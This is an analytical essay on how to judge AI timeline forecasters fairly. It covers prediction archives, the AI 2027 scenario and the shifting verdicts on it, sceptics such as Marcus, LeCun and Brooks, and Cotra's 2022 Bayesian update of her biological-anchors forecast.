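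The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also has an entry titled *Shane Legg*, which gives 2018 as his predicted arrival date and marks the case closed. But Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, so the Archive has recorded as a failure an outcome he thought 90% likely. The entry mentions that he "gave a distribution rather than a single date". The sentence it quotes from him doesn't appear in the interview it cites. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will have a reputation as a prophet for the same 2011 answers that the Archive lists as a failure.

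According to the Archive, Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. Given the trouble with Legg's quotation, this entry is worth checking against the book. If it is accurate, any assessment of Kurzweil should include this forecast alongside the one for 2029, and it would count against him even if AGI arrived in 2029.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is fairer, because it records successes as well as failures and publishes a grading rule for each claim. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, with one hit and four misses. Five cases are too few to establish much, so the true success rate of such forecasts could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The editors also say they log the "loudest" predictions, which favors bold claims about the near future over cautious ones. Claims with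 near dates are also settled first. Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, for example, is still pending. The 20% success rate is therefore at best an estimate for attention-getting forecasts with early deadlines.

Choosing old predictions after their results are known adds another risk. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger first listed this forecast in June 2026, five years after its deadline, and counts it as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to think his career advice was bad, but it doesn't settle whether the software could read scans better than radiologists, since a hospital might have superior software and still need the staff.

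The one hit comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did, and the Ledger credits Yudkowsky. But two people can bet on an event that both consider unlikely, as long as one thinks it more likely than the other does. Without their probabilities, we can tell only that Yudkowsky was closer, not whether he expected an AI to win gold.

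### People who give no date, and people who always say no

Few sceptics appear on these lists, partly because many never wrote down a date. The futurist Anders Sandberg suspects that predictions about technology are subject to publication bias. Pessimists may ignore the question because they think a technology impossible or irrelevant, or they may find their long timescales too uncertain to put in writing. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* makes the same argument about AI and adds that people are more likely to state a belief when they think others don't share it. AI Impacts (2015) also suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

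The size of this bias is uncertain. Surveys should be less biased, because they include people who wouldn't have volunteered a date. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups, the survey dates were up to two decades later, though it calls the comparison rough and made little effort to control for other differences. If most forecasts on record prove too early, AI forecasters as a whole will look more gullible than they were. If AGI arrives soon, people who privately thought it was centuries away will escape criticism because they left no forecasts on record.

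Some sceptics do speak up regularly, and their records can be very good for bad reasons. In his essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Scott Alexander imagines a futurist who responds to every announcement of a revolutionary technology by saying it won't change anything. He is nearly always right and has the best score in his field. Alexander objects that a rock with "nothing ever changes" carved into it would do just as well. In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees why everybody wants such a rock, since it suits anyone who only needs an answer that is almost always right.

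Alexander also imagines a queen who employs experts to watch a volcano that has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly belong to a cult that always says there will be no eruption. The queen promotes the cultists because they keep being right. The chance of 500 years without an eruption is about 61%, so the cult could easily run the whole institution before anyone found it out. Looking only at quiet years rewards people who always say no, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, where looking only at eruptions rewards people who always say yes.

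Alexander also warns of false consensus. Someone who is already 99.9% sure an event won't happen might consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become even more sure. If the experts were using the same rule of thumb he was, he has learned nothing and should have stayed at 99.9%.

Anyone who has said "no AGI this year" every year since the 1950s has been right so far. That record is almost no evidence that they studied AI progress, though it doesn't prove that they ignored it. The historian who kept his median at 2060 had studied the results of 2023 and written down what would change his mind. Whatever year AGI arrives, a judge could check whether those things had happened and whether he had changed his mind.

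## Verdicts on AI 2027 and its critics before any outcome

AGI has no agreed arrival date yet, so people use the latest news to judge which forecasters were right. *AI 2027* is a useful case because its forecasters kept a record of their medians and its critics kept commenting on them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, commentators judging the same forecast first took it very seriously, then called it a blunder, and then disagreed about whether it was nearly on schedule.

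### The scenario's year and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and speeds up AI research. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, follows by early 2028. People listened to the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, partly because a scenario he published in 2021 had held up well.

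Scott Alexander announced the project in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

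The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is in 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

The authors deserve some of the blame for the confusion. They put 2027 in the title, called the scenario their "best guess", and did not add a clarifying note to the front page until 22 November 2025. The note said that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. But anyone who read Alexander's announcement in April could have known this.

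### Reports of a delay

Both lead forecasters moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their medians for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August and "around 2030" in November. His co-author Eli Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2033 and then to 2035. On 31 December the group published a new forecasting model, and in January newspapers reported that the predicted apocalypse had been pushed back.

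The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the change similarly. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's article, gave the old date of 2027 alongside new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

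The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January that such comparisons mixed different kinds of numbers. The old date was the most likely year, while the new ones came from running the model once with every parameter set to its median. The website's default settings were also Lifland's, although several articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

Setting every parameter to its median doesn't necessarily give the median date. Suppose a project has two steps, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. If both steps take their median time, the project takes four years. But of the nine equally likely combinations, four take four years or less and five take ten or more, so the median is ten years. A forecaster could therefore publish "four years" and "ten years" from the same beliefs, and a journalist comparing them would report a six-year delay.

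On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a real lengthening of about two and a half years that the faulty comparison exaggerated. The AI Futures Project lists The Independent's article among those that made the faulty comparison, even though the article quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

Nearly nine months after the correction, Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had been 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and 2034 was a date for superintelligence calculated with Lifland's parameters. By the time Voss's article came out, Kokotajlo had also shortened his forecast again.

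People also disagreed about the cause of the delay. The Japanese editor Isshiki (一色, 2026) attributed it to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. In his notes on why he lengthened his timeline in 2025, Lifland instead mentioned corrections to the earlier model, evidence that AI was helping programmers less than he had thought, and early results from the new model. Isshiki also admitted to having thought the excitement over ChatGPT was overdone, and to recognising ChatGPT as a turning point only afterwards.

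In November, the critic Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had already written in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was narrowly true, since a median around 2030 implies slightly less than an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029. But Marcus also declared that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". He was treating a forecaster's change of mind as though it were the outcome, when the term runs until January 2029 and nothing had yet settled the question.

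Some of Marcus's criticism was better than this. In 2025 he called the scenario's logic "thin", an objection anyone could check at the time by reading the argument. He also said events were very unlikely to go exactly as described, which is true but applies to any detailed story about the future, including one in which AGI arrives in 2060.

### How to calculate a pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, judged the scenario more carefully in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast the world was moving through the scenario's milestones, where 100% means that progress is keeping up with the scenario and 50% means that it is half as fast. They found a pace of roughly 65% across their quantitative predictions and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track.

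OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure only in October. Progress that took two months in the scenario took about six in reality, roughly one-third of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion at that point in the scenario, so its pace was slightly above 100% of the scenario's.

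Lifland and Kokotajlo then stretched the rest of the scenario to match. Its rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the advance would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

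The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains the gap in a footnote, which says that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have needed a mean pace of only about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

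Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number, but a reader who cared mostly about the speed of investment could reasonably choose the higher one.

A single prediction can get two grades if it was published in two versions. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its figures for 80% reliability were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph its authors had shared with the public, because that graph contained an error.

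The lowest grade was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In a comment at Second Thoughts, a grader put the pace there at 17% and explained that this mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting level. *AI 2027* appeared before METR published its experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. According to the AI Futures Project, its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and although uplift rose during the year, by late 2025 it had only reached about the level the project had originally estimated for the start.

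By July 2026 the authors had more data and thought the overall pace was "more like 75%". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and average used. Some of this rise may come from changes in the grading. The authors had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and had begun grading uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. In one large mid-2025 miss, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

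They also acknowledged that their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey they had chosen. They thought the scenario's early-2026 section, on automated coding, looked very accurate, but the mid-2026 section described China merging its AI projects into a national effort, which did not seem to have happened.

Critics also err when they treat a pace below 100% as a failed forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected slower progress than the scenario depicts. In the scenario, AI reaches the human level about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was mid-2028, about 39 months after publication, which implies about 69% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. These figures assume the same pace throughout, which neither man believed, but they suggest that a grade of 65%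 was close to Kokotajlo's expectations and well ahead of Lifland's.

### Shorter again in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026) mainly concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, which put Kokotajlo's within about a year of where it was when *AI 2027* came out.

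Most of their reasons were new measurements. METR had released an improved set of tests and results for newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of how long it took for the length of task AI could handle to double, from five and a half months to four. For someone who thinks ten more doublings are needed, that change alone brings the date forward by 15 months.

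Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about another six months. This change is the part of the update most open to challenge, because it rests on his impression of one model rather than a measured trend. But the authors stated it openly, so a critic can reject it and still accept the rest.

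In a retrospective on the scenario's first year, Observer (2026) said that the authors had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier medians for the automated coder, not for AGI, and the article doesn't mention that the two had just shortened those forecasts.

The August update changed the dates only slightly, though its authors felt more confident in them. They had added two methods, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other using AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these and the METR trend all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement among three separate measurements would, because he chose the key values for each method himself. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the values, but admit that they might have been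 "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views.

By November they thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz thought they had gone somewhat too far and put the chance a little below 50%.

### GPT-5 and the sceptics

Sceptics went through the same cycle in reverse. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent months raising expectations. Many users found it only modestly better than what they already had. Two days later Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in a post. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and suggested that critics like Marcus were beginning to sound moderate.

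GPT-5's measured performance was roughly on trend, although people had expected it to be far above the trend. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. For o3, which OpenAI had released in April, the figure was about an hour and a half. METR had earlier found that this task length was doubling every seven months, which would raise an hour and a half to about two and a quarter hours in four months.

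GPT-5 was also a poor test of the claim that larger models had stopped improving. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months before GPT-5. Outsiders suspect that GPT-5 was built on the same underlying model as GPT-4o, from 2024. If so, its reception is weak evidence about what a much larger model could do. Marcus could fairly answer that companies would have trained larger models if doing so were still worthwhile. That point had already influenced Kokotajlo, who mentioned the "pretraining slowdown" when he moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, half a year before GPT-5.

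Twyman (2026), in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, reports second-hand that the podcaster Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours turned bearish in early 2026 and then publicly reversed himself. Twyman mentions the revisions to *AI 2027* as part of the bearish mood that winter. If those revisions influenced people, some were treating other forecasters' changes of mind as new evidence about AI, even though those changes came partly from fixes to a model.

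Twyman also describes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 dismissed AI's current output as "slop" and put AGI a decade away. By December, after trying new coding agents, he was comparing their effect on his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The December comparison doesn't necessarily contradict his October forecast, because AI could be transforming programming while AGI is still ten years away.

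By October 2026 Benjamin Todd was arguing that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The next month Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. In the same issue he complained that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

### What Marcus and LeCun have claimed

Marcus has made several claims, and some could prove right while others prove wrong, so asking whether he was right overall is not very useful. The same is true of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years. Both think language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world works, and according to Observer he has founded a research lab to build them.

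Rising benchmark scores don't necessarily count against either of them. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that someone with long timelines needn't expect scores to rise slowly, because they may doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Marcus has doubted this for years.

LeCun made one narrow prediction that failed. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

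Marcus and *AI 2027* both predicted that AI would still be unreliable in 2025, so its mistakes that year don't favour either side. Marcus's best-known complaint is that language models invent facts and make elementary mistakes, and they were still doing so in 2025. *AI 2027* described that year's agents as "in practice unreliable", which Lifland and Kokotajlo count among the scenario's successes. The two sides disagreed about how fast reliability would improve.

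Naam provides the best evidence for the sceptics on that question. He compared the scenario with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. He found that the length of research tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario had predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers, while ordinary work is messier.

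LeCun argues mathematically that language models are unreliable. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying correct. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would have a chance of less than one in 20,000.

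The formula is right, but its assumptions don't describe current coding agents, which run their programs, notice errors and fix them. Agents now finish jobs that take many thousands of tokens, so the argument fails to establish a limit on what language models can do. The weaker claim that long tasks are harder is still true.

Evidence about the economy is mixed. Marcus wrote in November 2025 that the United States was rebuilding its economy at enormous expense "around a myth". AI sales have been stronger than that suggests. Forecasters in a survey for 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, and by February 2026 Anthropic's coding product alone had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. But Marcus had predicted modest or nonexistent profits for 2025, and high revenue doesn't refute that or show whether customers became more productive.

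The claim that language models can't lead to AGI is hard to test, partly because people don't agree on what counts as a language model. Recent systems combine one with software tools and long training by trial and error. In July 2025 Marcus argued that two such systems, o3 and Grok 4, had "accidentally vindicated" his approach because they relied on symbolic tools such as code. He has a point, since these systems do more than predict text. But if he counts failures against language models and successes in favour of combining them with symbols, no result could count against him. It would help if he said in advance which kinds of system would prove him wrong.

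Neither LeCun's forecast of about a decade nor Marcus's claim about Trump's term has been settled yet, but Marcus also wrote down some tests in advance. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk didn't take up, that by 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks:

- explaining what is going on in a film
- reliably answering questions about a novel
- cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
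- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The last of these looks much less safe for Marcus than it did in 2022. Mowshowitz reports that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis exists in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, although that doesn't show AI can translate every proof. The kitchen task is safer for Marcus because it requires a robot.

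### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, has a better-dated record than either of them. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. For each development he gave an earliest year, a latest year, or both, or said it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. He predicted that no robot would be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He didn't expect to live to see a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does.

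Brooks's record is valuable because he can't change the questions, but he still has to judge whether each prediction came true. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 researchers would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. In January 2024 he counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction, although a year earlier he had expected something closer to Marcus's approach. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader might have left the question open.

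Brooks's passes so far on items such as the robot dog are weak evidence, because always predicting no change, like Alexander's rock, would have earned them too. He does better than the rock on items where he named a final year, because those predictions fail if the event doesn't happen by then. His list is mainly about machines in the physical world, so advances in mathematics or coding leave most of it untested. Slow progress with robots also wouldn't show that Marcus is right about language models.

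### The verdicts and the evidence

| Date | What happened | Said of the *AI 2027* authors | Said of the sceptics | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* appears | Alexander praises Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as mostly right | Marcus says leading podcasts would not let him reply | None yet on the scenario's predictions |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Kokotajlo himself moves his median to the end of 2029 | Newport finds critics like Marcus increasingly moderate | METR finds GPT-5 roughly on trend |
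| November 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo moves to around 2030, and the group publishes a new model | Marcus calls the scenario "postponed", and newspapers report a delay | Marcus says Kokotajlo now agrees with him | Slow coding benchmarks, METR's study of programmers, corrections to the old model |
| First half of 2026 | Coding agents spread, and the authors shorten their timelines | Observer still reports a delay | Wiblin gives up his bearish view | Faster growth in METR's task lengths, rapid revenue growth |
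| November 2026 | The authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Mowshowitz says many updates came months late, and Naam says the forecasts are far too high | Naam supports their doubts about benchmarks | METR's report from inside Anthropic, data on AI use at OpenAI and Google |

Verdicts changed more than the evidence did. In August 2025, a model that was roughly on trend considerably improved the sceptics' reputation because people compared it with Altman's promises. Reviewers could also reach opposite verdicts within weeks of each other. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader in autumn 2025 called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and put reality about a month behind the scenario. Weeks later, Marcus announced that the scenario had been postponed.

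### Whether the changing verdicts were rational

Defenders of the commentators could say that the commentators were updating on new evidence. AI progress looked slower in late 2025 and faster in early 2026, and people should change their minds when the evidence changes. Kokotajlo and Lifland did so too, at times lengthening their timelines and at times shortening them.

This defence works for views about the future. A policy adviser may have been right to expect AGI later after reading about METR's study of programmers, and then sooner after seeing the coding agents of 2026. She could also reasonably have changed her mind about whether the AI 2027 scenario would prove accurate. But she can't use either piece of news to judge whether Kokotajlo reasoned well in April 2025, because he had seen neither.

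Later news bears on the reasoning behind a forecast when it reveals a mistake that already existed. The error in the published graph and the faults in the model that its authors corrected in July were all there in April 2025, and a careful reader could have found them then. But the authors couldn't have read METR's study in April, because METR hadn't published it yet. A critic might still argue that they should have been less sure how much AI was helping programmers, but she would have to base that argument on what they knew in April.

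Readers can also judge the reasoning directly, with little need to infer its quality from results, because the authors published their model and explained many of their assumptions.

Naam rejects the forecasts but says he doesn't blame the forecasters, because they had to build their models before anyone had released data from real work. He separates these two judgments unusually well, and one can accept the distinction while disagreeing with him about the data. The sceptics deserve the same treatment. Good coding agents in 2026 don't show that Marcus was foolish to find GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, and GPT-5's poor reception didn't show that his 2022 arguments had been sound.

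Lifland's own forecast shows how unstable verdicts based on the latest news can be. In April 2025 the project's models predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Lifland chose a median of 2030 because he thought the models might be confused or leave something out. In August 2026 he compared the two dates and wrote that he was glad he had chosen the later one, because it now looked closer to the truth. Three months later he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system would presumably also be a superhuman coder, so the models' earlier dates now looked better. His reason for caution in 2025 was good throughout, and the errors he found in July 2025 were the kind he had allowed for.

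## Judging an update by the evidence of its time

A critic who wants to judge a forecaster without relying on this month's news can compare what the forecaster believed before, what she then learned, and how far she moved. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects the three. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

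posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, which is prior odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. She then sees evidence that is three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her posterior odds are about 0.53, a probability of 35%.

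The same evidence moves someone who began at 2% to about 6%, and someone who began at 50% to 75%. Both have updated correctly. A critic who finds 6% absurdly low should dispute the 2% starting point rather than the update.

Besides starting from a poor prior, a forecaster can miss evidence she should have found, or update in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. She can easily update too far by counting the same news several times. Suppose the doctoral student who left her history programme had read a newspaper article, a blog post and a friend's message, all about the same language model, and had treated each as three-to-one evidence. She would have multiplied her odds by 27, moving from 15% to 83%. The news justified multiplying them by only three, which would have taken her to 35%.

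### Reconstructing what a forecaster could have known

There is no reference value for the likelihood ratio of a new language model, but a judge can check whether a forecaster's ratio was defensible by collecting the evidence available at the time. Dated papers and test results show what was public, and the forecaster's stated reasons show what she used. Rival arguments already in print are also useful, because the forecaster had the chance to answer them.

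An objection published in 2021 may rely only on facts that everyone knew in 1988, so the judge should check when the facts became known and not just when the objection was published. The judge should also look for evidence against what eventually happened, because people who know the outcome tend to discount such evidence, as Fischhoff's students did.

How much evidence a forecaster should have found depends on her position. A student who spends a weekend on a forecast can reasonably miss a paper that a full-time researcher ought to have read.

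### Cotra's biological anchors

Critics can examine Ajeya Cotra's forecast this way because she published her reasons, her doubts and, later, an account of why she changed her mind. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, worked on the forecast from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*.

The report is about transformative AI. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

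Her model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers could afford. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. For some of her guesses, she started from the amount of computing a human brain does and estimated how much training an artificial network of similar power would require. That depends partly on how long the network has to work before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning a difficult new skill might have to work for hours first. Another guess, meant to be very high, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed over the course of evolution.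 Cotra called these guesses anchors and combined them in a weighted average.

She then projected how quickly the price of computation would fall, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when companies can afford the computation it requires. The model's estimated probability of this was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

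### The update of August 2022

Two years later Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, reported a much earlier forecast.

| | Her view in 2020 | Her view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50% chance by | about 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% chance by | about 2064 | about 2050 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |

Most people noticed the ten-year shift in Cotra's median. Stein-Perlman (2022) announced it on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding that Cotra gave about a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, because people might otherwise think she considered the world safe until 2040.

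In a footnote, Cotra worked out the likelihood ratio for 2036. Her odds had risen from 15/85 to 35/65, a factor of 3.05. Three-to-one evidence is fairly modest, even though a ten-year jump in timelines sounds dramatic.

That ratio also reflects Cotra's further thinking, as well as two years of news. She said that most of her updates came from thought and conversation rather than events. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes that people immediately see everything their evidence implies. Nobody does, so a forecaster can reasonably change her mind without any news. But if the new argument is good and she could have found it earlier, the change counts against her old forecast.

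Cotra's most important reason was an argument of this kind. In 2020 she had pictured a transformative system doing almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If human researchers needed ten years to produce an AI scientist, a field moving ten times as fast would need one year. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so she lowered her estimate of the computation required. She also decided that the first transformative systems wouldn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made some of the most computationally demanding training in her model unnecessary.

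The idea of AI improving AI was already decades old in 2020, so a full-time researcher could have used this argument then. The argument was also open to dispute. In the comments under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader objected that a shortage of computing power often holds up AI research, and that automated researchers wouldn't relieve it.

Another of Cotra's reasons was that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her model assumed that this amount would double every two and a half years, so the error was equal to about eight years of falling prices. It moved her final date by less than that because spending was also growing and algorithms were improving. The mistake was about conditions in 2020, so in principle someone could have caught it then.

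### What had happened in the meantime

Between the two posts, OpenAI released Codex, which writes computer code, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Cotra gave more weight to the general observations that larger models had kept improving when they might have hit a limit, and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. The continued improvement of larger models moved her only a little, because she had already assigned an 80% chance in her forecasting model that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work.

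Cotra didn't count every advance as a reason for shorter timelines. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, had learned how video games work from a couple of hours of play, and some people took this as a sign that AI could learn as efficiently as humans. She disagreed because the system had spent those hours learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which she thought a person would grasp in a minute or less.

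The 2022 Chinchilla paper was harder to interpret, and people disagreed even about whether it should lengthen or shorten timelines. It showed that developers should train a language model of a given size on more data than they had thought. Cotra's model set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so needing more data meant needing more computation and waiting longer. A reader replied that the old training method still worked, so finding a better one could only reduce the computation needed for progress. Both arguments are valid, but the first assumes that AGI requires a network of a certain size, and the second that it requires a certain level of performance.

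Cotra also wrote that companies had sold fewer useful products based on language models than she had expected, which she took as a reason for somewhat longer timelines. The inference was reasonable in August 2022, though it is easy to mock now because ChatGPT came out less than four months later. It wasn't the only possible inference, and a reader suggested at the time that large companies were holding their models back for fear of embarrassment. A critic can fairly use that objection against her today, but not the release of ChatGPT, which hadn't happened when she wrote.

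### Whether three to one was reasonable

An example with invented numbers shows that a ratio of about three was defensible. If transformative AI is coming by 2036, progress had very probably not stalled by 2022, so continued progress might have a 95% chance in that case and 80% otherwise. The surprising benchmark scores might have a 50% chance if it is coming by 2036 and 30% otherwise. The ratios are about 1.2 and 1.7, which multiply to about 2 if the observations are independent (they probably aren't quite). To reach three, further thought would have to supply another factor of about 1.5. A sceptic who thought the benchmarks meant little would have updated less than Cotra did, and someone convinced by the argument about automating AI research could have updated more.

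The shape of her new distribution was easier to fault. Her probability of transformative AI rose by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only one point a year from 2040 to 2050. If 2040 passed without transformative AI, she would have given it just a 20% chance over the next ten years. Readers pointed this out at once, using only her published figures. Cotra answered that spending couldn't keep growing so quickly, so progress would eventually slow. That explains why the rate should fall at some point, but as another reader replied, she would have to be quite sure that the slowdown would come right around 2040.

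Cotra also worried that she was updating her forecast too slowly. A bigger change would make people doubt that her earlier view had been reasonable, which gave her a motive to stay close to it. She saw pressures toward shorter timelines too. Most of her friends believed in them, and they made her choice of career look better. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though she thought most of the world would have called them too early.

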